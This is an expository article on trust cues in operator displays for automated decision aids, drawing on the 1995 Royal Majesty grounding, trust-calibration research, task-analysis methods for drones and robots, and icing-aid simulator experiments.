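# Trust cues in operator displays for automated decision aids

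## What is a trust cue, and why do operators need one?

A trust cue is a display element that gives the operator of an automated system evidence of how well the system is performing. The operator uses it to judge how much to rely on the system in a given case. An operator here is anyone who supervises automation through a screen, such as a ship's officer watching an autopilot or a controller with several drones in the air. The automation may act by itself, or it may be a decision aid, which recommends, classifies or plans but lets the operator accept or overrule its output. Research on trust cues is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the evidence comes from accidents and experiments in aviation, shipping and process control.

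### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

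A small fault began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the ship's GPS antenna started to separate at its connector. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass readings. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea then gradually carried the ship west-southwest of its track.

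The receiver's 3-by-3.5-inch screen showed SOL, meaning that the unit had no valid satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. The receiver also gave a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch spent most of his time. Its maker, Raytheon, had provided a switch for an external alarm, but the installer never connected it. Nothing visibly changed on the console, where the officers watched a radar screen overlaid with an electronic map that still showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

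The console stayed the same because two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would report a failure. Raytheon's receiver marked its position data as invalid with a status bit. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that bit, because its designers expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot did keep a separate dead-reckoned position, and it sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm could not go off.

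The officers had some reason to expect the alarm to sound if the GPS signal was lost. On earlier voyages the signal had dropped out for a few minutes at a time, and the map had then jumped about on the radar screen and the alarm had usually sounded. The NTSB thought this could have led the crew to treat the alarm, a backup, as the main sign of a bad position, which Wiener and Curry, writing about flight decks in 1980, called a primary/backup inversion. All the watch officers testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant and had seen them before. None of them noticed the letters on this voyage, though they read coordinates off the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position by hand. The plotted positions agreed with the map because both came from the same receiver.

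A second receiver in the chart room used Loran-C, a radio navigation system with stations on land, and after the grounding it showed the ship's actual position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed.

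The last chances to catch the error came that evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 17 miles to the west, but glare on the water kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

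In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first, followed by inadequate training by the cruise line, design deficiencies in the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The word "overreliance" covers both what the officers expected of the navigation system and what they did as a result, but researchers distinguish the two. Trust is the operator's expectation that an aid will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how well the aid performs in a given situation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output.

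The separation of trust from reliance comes largely from Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004). Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or an act. Lee and See put these in a sequence in which beliefs about the automation lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. They define trust as the attitude because other factors intervene before anyone acts. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues note in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) that behaviour that looks like trust may result from time pressure or conformity with other people. A researcher who records only whether operators accepted an aid's advice has therefore measured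 reliance and can't be sure whether they trusted the aid.

Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation that is not fit for the task, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job. The Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. Lee and See cite paper mills as a case of disuse, because some operators there rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Overtrust, meaning more trust than the aid's trustworthiness warrants, tends to produce misuse, while undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, tends to produce disuse.

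There is some evidence against making officers more suspicious of automation as a general remedy. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a point for further study, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. A generally distrustful crew would also have given up a system that had served the ship well for three and a half years, whereas the officers needed trust that fell when the antenna cable failed.

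### What makes trust appropriate

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits capability. The first is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in the automation matches what it can do.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an aid's accuracy varies between 55% and 95% with the conditions, but the operator's expectation of it only varies between 80% and 90%. The resolution is poor because a large change in the aid's accuracy produces a small change in trust. The operator's average expectation could still be about right.

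Trust can be functionally or temporally specific. It is functionally specific when it attaches to a particular part or mode of the system. On the Royal Majesty, the steering worked throughout, but the source of the positions that the autopilot received had failed. An officer with functionally specific trust could have trusted the steering while distrusting the position source. Trust is temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, including those caused by changes in the situation. The officers' trust reflected the system's long-term record, so it may have been well calibrated to the navigation system's performance over its life, but it was badly wrong on the night of 10 June.

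An operator also needs information about the automation on which to base trust, and Lee and See distinguish three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past: its reliability, predictability, and competence at the operator's task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

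The officers had plenty of information about performance, nearly all of it favorable, but information about process would have helped them more. The position alarm compared two calculations that could both draw on the same compass and speed readings. Anyone who understood this would have known that a silent alarm did not confirm the ship's position once the GPS receiver had lost its satellites. The NTSB thought the watch officers probably did not know this. The receiver's purpose mattered too, because Raytheon had designed it in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device, before the GPS satellite system was fully operational and when dead reckoning was common. A fallback signaled by a one-second chirp was presumably tolerable when the navigator stood in front of the unit, but much less so when the unit sat in another room and fed an autopilot.

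Drawing on research into trust between people, Lee and See expect trust to be volatile when it has only one basis and more robust when it has several. The officers' trust seems to have come mostly from performance, yet it was very stable, probably because their screen never showed any evidence of bad performance.

### How a cue reaches the operator's judgement

Schlicker and colleagues examine how information about a system affects a person's judgement of it. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, they assume that nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. People infer it from cues, much as they infer that a stranger is extraverted from talkativeness and colourful clothes. Schlicker and colleagues apply to machines the psychologist Funder's four conditions for judging other people accurately, two of which concern the system and two the person judging it.

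- **Relevance.** The cue must correlate with how trustworthy the system actually is. Test results on the task at hand usually do. A famous brand does so only weakly, and a human-like appearance need not do so at all, since a designer can give one to any system, good or bad.
- **Availability.** The cue must be accessible to the person. The quality of the data used to train a classifier may be highly relevant, but most users have no way to see it.
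- **Detection.** The person must notice the cue. Low contrast, a hidden link, time pressure or divided attention can all prevent this.
- **Utilization.** The person must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. People often fail here by letting a few personal experiences with a system outweigh the results of large-scale testing.

If any of the four conditions fails, the judgement suffers, no matter how well the other three are met. The model is a theoretical proposal based on earlier findings, and the paper does not test it experimentally. Its immediate use is to diagnose which condition has failed, since each needs a different fix.

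On the Royal Majesty, the letters SOL and DR were a fully relevant cue, because they appeared when the satellite position was lost and indicated exactly that. The map on the console was irrelevant to the fault, because it showed the ship on its track whether the positions came from satellites or dead reckoning. The position alarm's silence was worse, because it had been a fairly good cue during earlier dropouts, when a bad position usually set the alarm off, but carried no information in this kind of failure.

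The officer could see the two abbreviations and the Loran-C position in the chart room, but not at the console, where he did most of his work. The autopilot could not compare the two receivers for him.

Detection failed in two ways. The chirp sounded for one second in another room, and the NTSB thought the officers probably could not hear it. The letters were in front of anyone who came to read the coordinates, but the officers kept copying down the numbers without attending to the letters. Displaying a cue is not enough if it is tiny and sits beside the figures the operator came to read.

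The second officer on the bridge that evening detected the cues in the lookouts' reports, but utilization failed because he gave them almost no weight against the map. The NTSB explained this partly by saying that the most salient cues tend to bias people's diagnosis of a situation, and described the officers as "sailing the map display".

The NTSB's proposed fixes fall into similar categories. It wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silences them, which would improve detection. It wanted the status of key equipment to be visible from the console, which would improve availability. It also wanted bridge systems to compare several independent receivers and alert the crew to discrepancies, which would have provided a relevant cue that the position alarm could not.

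Schlicker and colleagues distinguish between accurate and justified assessments of a system, which affects how much to blame the crew. An assessment is accurate if it matches the system's real trustworthiness, and justified if the person made proper use of the cues that were available and detected. An assessment can be one without the other, and they warn that talk of "calibrated trust" can blur the difference, so that a person is blamed for missing a cue that was never there. An officer who stayed at the console on the first afternoon had arguably justified but inaccurate trust in the map. That trust was no longer justified by the time the second officer had missed a buoy and heard about red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. The NTSB was stricter, and held that relying solely on the alarm was inappropriate even for officers who did not know its limits.

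The same authors also prefer the term "trustworthiness cue", because the cue is evidence about the system. Both this and the older term, "trust cue", mean an element of the display that an operator can use to judge the aid.

### What a single reliability figure leaves out

Testing the aid thoroughly and printing the result on the display would not fully solve these problems, as an invented example shows. An operator supervises a fleet of survey drones. Before each flight, a decision aid classifies the planned route as safe or unsafe, and the operator either accepts the classification or judges the route alone. Out of every 100 routes, 75 have clear weather and 25 have fog. The aid does very well in clear weather and poorly in fog, while the operator is equally good in both.

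| | Routes per 100 | Aid is right | Operator alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 75 | 95% | 75% |
| Fog | 25 | 55% | 75% |
| All routes | 100 | 85% | 75% |

If the operator never relies on the aid, 75% of the decisions are right. If the operator always relies on it, 85% are right (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 55). If the operator relies on it in clear weather and decides alone in fog, 90% are right (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75). The five-point gain over always relying on the aid comes from the quarter of routes with fog, where the operator's accuracy is 20 points higher than the aid's.

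Now suppose the display shows one number, the aid's true overall accuracy of 85%. Because the number is the same for every route, the operator cannot use it to tell a good classification from a doubtful one. An operator who knows only that the aid is right 85% of the time, and a person working alone 75%, does best by accepting every classification, and will be right 85% of the time. Checking some routes at random lowers that figure. If the operator relies on the aid for a fraction *q* of the routes, chosen without regard to the weather, the expected share of right decisions is 75 + 10*q* per cent, which is highest when *q* is 1. An operator who relied on the aid for 85% of the routes would be right 83.5% of the time.

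The 85% figure is still useful because it justifies using the aid, which brings ten points. But it has no relevance, in Schlicker and colleagues' sense, to the choice between one route and the next, because a constant cannot correlate with anything. In Lee and See's terms, an operator who expects 85% on every route has trust that is calibrated on average but lacks resolution and temporal specificity. That operator undertrusts the aid by 10 points in clear weather and overtrusts it by 30 in fog, and the two errors cancel over the 100 routes.

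The operator needs a cue that distinguishes the two kinds of route, such as a mark beside each fog route showing the aid's record in fog. The fog itself may not be enough, because an operator can see from the forecast that a route is foggy without knowing that the aid performs poorly in fog. A display of system confidence, the aid's own estimate of the chance that its present output is right, could also work if the estimate fell in fog as it should.

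Such a cue also has to be reasonably accurate. Let *d* be the share of fog routes on which it warns the operator to set the aid aside, and *f* the share of clear routes on which it does so by mistake. If the operator heeds every warning and still gets 75% of routes right when working alone, the operator's overall accuracy is 85 + 5*d* − 15*f* per cent. A mistaken warning lowers accuracy on a route by 20 points, as much as a correct one raises it, but clear routes are three times as common as fog routes. So a cue that caught every fog route but also appeared on a third of the clear ones would leave the operator at 85%, the same as with no cue.

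Whether 55% accuracy is bad depends on who is using the aid. Schlicker and colleagues treat trustworthiness as relative to a person's own standards. In their example, a medical system is right 85% of the time. A novice who does worse alone might reasonably call it trustworthy, while an expert might ask for 95%. A trainee who got only 50% of foggy routes right would do well to rely on the drone aid in any weather, and a cue that led the trainee to overrule it in fog would do harm.

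De Visser, Cohen, Freedy and Parasuraman (2014) set out a method for designing trust cues. The designer first identifies the tasks whose outcome depends on whether the operator relies on the aid correctly. The designer then chooses what information about the aid the operator needs for those tasks and classifies it using a taxonomy the paper provides. After that, the designer decides how to draw the cue and when to show it.

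## In which of the operator's tasks does trust matter?

Most of an operator's tasks need no trust cue. De Visser and colleagues' method starts by finding the tasks that do, which are called trust-critical tasks. On any other task, a cue takes up screen space and attention without helping the operator.

### A test for trust-critical tasks

A task is trust-critical if it meets four conditions:

1. The aid can be wrong. If it never is, the operator should simply accept its output.
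2. The operator can act otherwise. This takes the authority to overrule the aid, and also something to go on, such as a second instrument or a view out of the window.
3. An error is costly enough to be worth preventing.
4. There is time to check before the damage happens.

Determining the ship's position on the Royal Majesty met all four conditions. The GPS position was wrong for more than a day, the chart room had a working Loran-C receiver, and the error caused the ship to run aground on a shoal.

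If a task fails one of the conditions, the designer's effort should go elsewhere. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated humanoid robot that a person operated over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The operator could therefore do little to help the robot keep its balance, so the team put its effort into a reliable walking algorithm. A cue about the robot's balance at each step would have come too late to use. Choosing the robot's path is a separate task that allows much more time, and it may well meet the conditions. Whether a task meets them therefore depends on how finely the designer divides up the work.

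### Hybrid cognitive task analysis

An analyst can study an existing job by watching and questioning the people who do it, but a new kind of system has no operators yet. Hybrid cognitive task analysis, which Nehme, Scott, Cummings and Furusho presented in 2006, starts instead from a written scenario and a list of mission goals. In *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues used this method to design MAVIES, the Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Insertion-Extraction System. One person supervises a cargo drone and two scout drones as they deliver or collect supplies or people in missions such as medical evacuation and search and rescue. The project was a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and United Technologies Research Center.

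The analysis begins with a scenario task overview, which divides the mission into phases and lists the tasks in each. MAVIES has five phases: mission assignment, takeoff, en route, insertion-extraction, and return to base. Macbeth and colleagues listed 28 tasks across these phases and labelled each one continuous or sequential.

They then drew an event flow diagram, a flowchart of what the operator does in each phase. It had 91 blocks, including 39 processes, 20 decisions and 14 loops. Each block has a code, such as P9 or L3, so that designers can trace later requirements back to it. Three monitoring loops run throughout the mission and can interrupt other work, for instance when a drone is low on fuel.

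The monitoring loops deserve as much attention as the 20 decision blocks when identifying trust-critical tasks. An operator who relies on a monitor that shows no alarm makes no visible decision. For example, the officers of the Royal Majesty relied on the GPS receiver that night without explicitly deciding to.

The third step is to draw a decision ladder, a type of diagram that Rasmussen developed, for each complex decision. Rectangles stand for information-processing activities, such as evaluating a route, and ovals for the knowledge they produce. In MAVIES, one ladder covers whether the cargo drone has a suitable route. It starts when there is no route yet or when something has compromised the current one. The operator sets constraints, such as how close the route may come to hostile forces or obstacles. The next activities are to evaluate how safe each route is now, how efficient it is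 in fuel and flight time, and how safe it will remain during the flight. The routes are then ranked, and the operator selects and confirms one. If none is suitable, the scouts search again.

A traditional ladder doesn't specify whether a person or a computer performs each activity. Macbeth and colleagues thought this impractical for activities that require optimizing several variables at once, which people do badly when there are many options and little time. They gave these activities their own symbol, a rectangle with a curved line, to show that a person will probably need help from automation.

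Shaded notes beside the ladder list the levels of automation that a designer could choose, on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. For evaluating the safety of a route, the ladder offers three:

- At level 1 the operator classifies the route as suitable or unsuitable.
- At level 4 the automation recommends a classification.
- At level 6 the automation classifies the route, and the operator has a limited time to veto the result.

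Macbeth and colleagues' ladder helps identify trust-critical tasks, although that was not their aim. The curved line marks work that the operator probably cannot redo unaided, so the designer has to ask what the operator could do instead. In MAVIES, the operator can draw a route by hand, or change the constraints in a "what-if" tool and compare the resulting routes. The level of automation affects how much time the operator has. At level 6, if the veto period is shorter than the time needed to inspect a route, the task fails the fourth condition and the operator's approval means little.

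The last step is to derive display requirements from the ladders and the event flow. Macbeth and colleagues wrote 50 situation awareness requirements, each covering what the operator must perceive, what it means, and what it will lead to. For route safety, the operator must see hostile forces, weather and obstacles, understand whether the current route is safe or compromised, and predict how an unsafe route would affect the schedule.

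On the resulting map, the automation colours a route blue if it is safe, red if it is unsafe, and yellow if it cannot determine which. The yellow is a simple trust cue because it shows where the automation has no answer. But the blue does not show whether a route qualified as safe easily or only just, or how often blue routes turn out to be dangerous. The paper's example requirements concern the vehicles and their surroundings rather than the reliability of the safety evaluation. Macbeth and colleagues report no test with operators, so it is unknown whether people rely on the colours appropriately.

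### From a drone's functions to design requirements

An analysis can also start from what the machine does, as Johnson (2016) did for a hypothetical surveillance drone in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The drone would replace a crewed helicopter that a warship sends out to identify vessels beyond the range of the ship's sensors. It would search out of radio contact, so nobody could watch or correct it. Once back in range, it would send a contact report, which might be all that the ship's crew ever learned about the area. The crew's trust-critical task is deciding whether to act on that report.

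Johnson divided the search, detection, tracking and identification of vessels into 37 functions. He classed 25 as non-reasoning because they only store or look up data, calculate things like speed and bearing, or operate sensors. The other 12 are reasoning functions, which replace human thinking by optimizing, recognizing images or comparing data. For each group, he asked how the functions' purpose, process and performance (Lee and See's three kinds of information) would affect what people know, perceive and believe about the drone. He derived "trust needs" from the answers and wrote software requirements based on those needs.

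One of the reasoning functions determines the search pattern, using an algorithm that looks for the best way to cover an area given the drone's position, sensor limits, instructions and remaining mission time. But "best" could mean the quickest search, the most complete coverage, the best use of the sensors, or the greatest safe distance from other vessels. The designer may have weighted these goals differently than the crew would. A crew that doesn't know the weighting has to either accept the pattern blindly, which risks overtrust, or reject what may be a good one.

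Training before the mission would help, but Johnson thought it might not be enough, because the best pattern can change as time runs down. The crew therefore needs to know which pattern the drone chose and why. This led to two requirements, that the contact report include the search route and that it include the factors the search pattern optimizes.

Suppose the drone's report describes one fishing vessel and nothing else. If the drone searched for complete coverage, the crew has fairly good evidence that the rest of the area is empty. If it kept its distance from other vessels or searched quickly because time was short, that evidence is much weaker. The search pattern affects how the crew should read the report, even though no one on the ship chose it or would list it among their tasks.

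Johnson also kept some information out of the report. One function determines whether a detection is new or belongs to a vessel that the drone is already tracking. He concluded that the crew could learn the criteria beforehand, and that reporting every decision would be unnecessary and might confuse them. He also left out the full list of vessels that might match a contact, though he wanted the report to include the closest matches when the drone couldn't make an identification.

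His final list had 11 trust needs. He did not build an interface, test the requirements on anyone, or rank the needs by how serious an error would be. None of the 11 covers how often the drone misidentifies a vessel, although the report must include the image and the features that led to the identification. A crew member who knows ships could use these to check the drone's conclusion, which satisfies the second condition of the test.

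### Interdependence analysis

The analysis in Johnson and colleagues puts the person and the machine in the same table. (Its lead author is Matthew Johnson, not the Johnson who wrote the thesis.) The rows list subtasks and the capacities each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting or deciding. The columns list different ways to share the work, each with a performer and one or more supporters. The analyst then colours the cells as follows:

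| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help if the task is to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

The designer can look for tasks with a yellow performer and a yellow supporter, where the machine may be wrong and the person may be able to correct it. These tasks meet the first two conditions of the test. The table has no columns for the consequences of an error or the time a check takes, so the designer has to add both.

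Once the designers decide which kinds of support to allow, they derive three kinds of requirement that apply to both the person and the machine. Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

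Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one. A person could judge better but had to see the obstacle (observability). The person's answer had to change what the robot did (directability), and the robot had to ask for help before going on (predictability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

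This arrangement works only when the robot's classification is uncertain. If the robot classifies a rock as tall grass with high confidence, it will not request help, and the person gets no picture. If such mistakes are likely, the designer has to let the person see obstacles that the robot has already classified as passable.

The humanoid robot, a harder test of the method, competed in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. Their table already showed a problem, because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the playback gave the operator no chance to do so. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the sequence and see each movement before it happened. This made the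 robot observable and predictable, but an error still meant abandoning the sequence and recording it again. So they also let the operator modify, repeat or skip a movement.

In the five hose runs of the competition, the operator used about ten scripts per run and intervened in half of them. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The team placed first of 26 overall, though many other differences between the teams could explain that. The operator needed to be able to act on a problem as well as see it, and this result is more useful for designing trust cues than the ranking.

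Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, argue that roles should not be assigned on capacity alone. A team member must also be willing to take on the role, and external factors such as workload and permissions must allow it. Johnson and Bradshaw (2021) had already added trust to the interdependence analysis table, but only trust in the performer. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also rate trust in the supporter.

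This matters for a display because the supporter is often the operator. An operator who can check a route well may be unable to do so while five other drones need attention, but the original table would still show a yellow cell. The evidence for the extended version is thin. It consists of two interviews with pairs of participants and a focus group of five experts, all of whom discussed the table but did not use it to build a system.

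### What the methods miss

Macbeth and colleagues' analysis is good at finding when an operator has to choose and shows which facts about the mission the choice requires. Johnson's function-by-function analysis finds choices within the software, such as the search pattern, that an operator would not think to mention. Interdependence analysis shows most directly whether a person can improve the result. But it gives the machine one colour for each capacity, so, as with a single reliability figure, an aid that fails at random looks the same as one that fails whenever there is fog.

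None of these works measures how many trust-critical tasks its method misses. The methods are most likely to miss rare failures, because an analyst can only record failures that someone has thought of, and experts mostly think of those they have encountered.

Suppose a failure occurs at random on one flight in 1,000. An expert with 500 flights has a 61% chance of never having seen it. The chance that nobody on a panel of five such experts has seen it is about 8%, but this rises to 78% if the failure occurs on one flight in 10,000. The real figure is probably higher, since an expert may have been through a failure without recognizing it.

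Operators' experience can also mislead an analyst. If asked what happens when the GPS signal drops out, the officers of the Royal Majesty could have truthfully answered that the map jumps about and the alarm usually sounds. But the dangerous case depended on the status bit that the autopilot did not read, and no watch officer would have known about that.

To look for such cases, a designer can suppose that each input the aid depends on fails in turn without warning, and work out what the operator would see. If the display would look normal, the task is a candidate even if no expert has mentioned it. Accident reports and simulated faults can also reveal candidates. Rare use is also a poor reason to drop an option from the design. In the hose runs, Johnson and colleagues' operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm and 1% by controlling the joints individually, but three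 of the five runs would have failed without that 1%.

### Five tasks in the survey drone example

The operator of the invented survey drones has at least five tasks. The drones have some automation of their own, separate from the aid that classifies routes.

| Task | Can the automation be wrong? | Can the operator act otherwise? | Is an error costly? | Is there time to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
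| Assign survey areas to drones | No automation involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept or change a planned route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before takeoff |
| Monitor a drone returning on low battery | Yes | No, the return is automatic | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid another aircraft at close range | Yes | In principle | Yes | No, only a second or so |
| Discard photographs that the software marks as blurred | Yes | Yes | No, a drone can retake them | Yes |

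Only the route decision meets every condition for being trust-critical. The aid is wrong on 45% of foggy routes, the operator can redraw a route or keep the drone on the ground, a crash destroys the drone, and the operator has until takeoff to decide. The battery task would also become trust-critical if a later version let the operator cancel an automatic return. So would the photograph task if the drones were surveying flood damage that would be gone the next day.

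How costly an error must be, and how much time is enough, depends on the numbers. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy on a route and *h* the operator's accuracy when working alone. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision and *k* the cost of the time it takes to judge the route. Setting the aid aside then brings an expected gain of

(*h* − *a*)*L* − *k*.

Suppose a wrong decision wastes an hour of work on average, and judging a route takes the operator five minutes. (This treats a crash and a needlessly cancelled flight alike, which a real analysis should not.) In fog, the operator is right 75% of the time and the aid 55%, so judging the route alone saves an average of 0.20 × 60 − 5 = 7 minutes compared with following the aid. In clear weather, the operator is still right 75% of the time but the aid is right 95% of the time, so judging alone loses an average of 17 minutes.

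A cue could save the operator at most 175 minutes per 100 routes here. That is how much time an operator who knew which routes to judge without the aid would save compared with one who accepted every classification. The saving disappears once judging a route takes 12 minutes or more. At 15 minutes, the operator would do better to accept the aid's classification even in fog, so the task would no longer be trust-critical.

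## What information should the display give?

After finding a trust-critical task, a designer lists what the operator could usefully know about the aid and then shortens the list. Duez, Zuliani and Jamieson (2006), in *Trust by design*, derived such a list from an analysis of the automation itself. *Toward designing for trust in database automation*, a paper from the same Toronto laboratory, explains why this analysis is necessary. Lee and See base trust on information about an aid's purpose, process and performance, but a designer still has to work out which facts about a particular tool belong in each category.

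The Toronto method describes the automation in an abstraction hierarchy, a set of descriptions of one system at several levels. The top level covers what the system is for, and the bottom level covers the resources it uses. The designer then turns the descriptions into a list of facts about purpose, process and performance. The paper does this for automated database tools. For the aid that classifies survey drone routes, the list might look like this:

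| Kind of information | Candidates for the display |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Types of drone and terrain the designers had in mind; whether they preferred cancelled flights to crashes |
| Process | Hazards the aid checks for; the hazard closest to this route; age of the weather forecast; how the aid weighs one hazard against another |
| Performance | Overall accuracy; accuracy in the present weather; hit and false-alarm rates; confidence in this classification; results of the last ten flights |

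That makes eleven items for a single yes-or-no decision.

### Information that can change the decision

An item belongs on the display if at least one of its possible values would lead the operator to act differently, and better. Overall accuracy fails this test because it is 85% on every route. The designers' preference for cancelled flights is worth knowing, but it doesn't change either, so the operator can learn it in training. The age of the forecast passes because an operator might accept a classification based on a ten-minute-old forecast but reject the same one based on yesterday's.

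Items that fail the test still take time to read. In the drone example, a perfect cue would save 175 minutes per 100 routes, or 105 seconds per route, so a display that takes longer than that to read takes more time than it can save. Reading all eleven items at five seconds each would use up a little over half the saving.

A crowded display also makes the important item easier to miss, as the officers of the Royal Majesty missed two abbreviations beside the coordinates. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a helmet display for pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a simulated dogfight. Altitude, speed, heading and target data left little room on the display. The designers added three items: whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive, its estimated chance of winning, and a warning of the next hard manoeuvre. Pilots found the first useful, but some wanted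 to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive.

Designers often ask operators what they want to see. The answers are useful, but they tend to reflect the cues operators already have. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey for a planned system that would detect ice by its effect on how the aircraft flies. The researchers sent 6,407 questionnaires to pilots at nine regional airlines and analysed 386 replies. Of these pilots, 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. Relatively few mentioned a loss of airspeed, a need for more power, or odd trim adjustments by the autopilot. But a pilot can't see the tail, may see very little at night, and has to suspect ice before looking. A designer who relied only on the replies might have given pilots a better view of the wing and left out information about the aircraft's performance.

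Varying the information and seeing whether decisions improve is safer than only asking operators what they need. In *Cockpit Weather Information System Requirements for Flight Operations in Icing Conditions*, Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman followed a survey of pilots' needs with a web experiment of this kind. In the experiment described in *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions*, 230 pilots chose routes in four scenarios, using displays that differed in sensor range, the number of severity levels, and whether they showed the ice from the side as well as from above. Every display led to better decisions than the existing text reports, and a side view helped further. The side view probably helped because a pilot can often escape ice by climbing or descending, and a map seen from above doesn't show which would work.

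### What wrong advice costs

The case for displaying an aid's current reliability comes largely from two experiments on icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

Bragg and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two displays for helping pilots respond to icing. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The information was right 70% of the time.

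Accurate information reduced stalls, but inaccurate information greatly increased them. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong.

If the aid was right in 70% of the cases behind these figures, pilots who used it stalled about 39% of the time overall (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often with it than without it. If a perfect trust cue had shown pilots when the aid was wrong, and they had then done as well as the unaided group, they would have stalled only about 22% of the time. These estimates are rough because the stall figures combine the two displays, and because the aid's errors may not have been equally common on approaches with and without ice.

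Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more in unfamiliar icing conditions. They concluded that a status display may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. One likely reason is that pilots could check a status display against other evidence. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that comes with icing, so a pilot told that the ice was on the tail could compare this with how the aircraft was behaving. A pilot given only a recommended action first had to work out the diagnosis behind it.

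Bragg and colleagues think a command display may still be preferable when the pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if the response is sometimes wrong. The drone operator has until takeoff to decide, so the argument for status information applies. The operator can check "mast 30 metres from the route" on a map, but not "unsafe".

### Overall reliability or current confidence

After this experiment, Bragg and colleagues listed the calibration of pilots' trust among the problems to work on next. Their draft cockpit display already had a space for a continually updated reliability figure. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the idea in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability.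 The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance. Taylor describes the display as a trend showing the current level of confidence and its recent history.

The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

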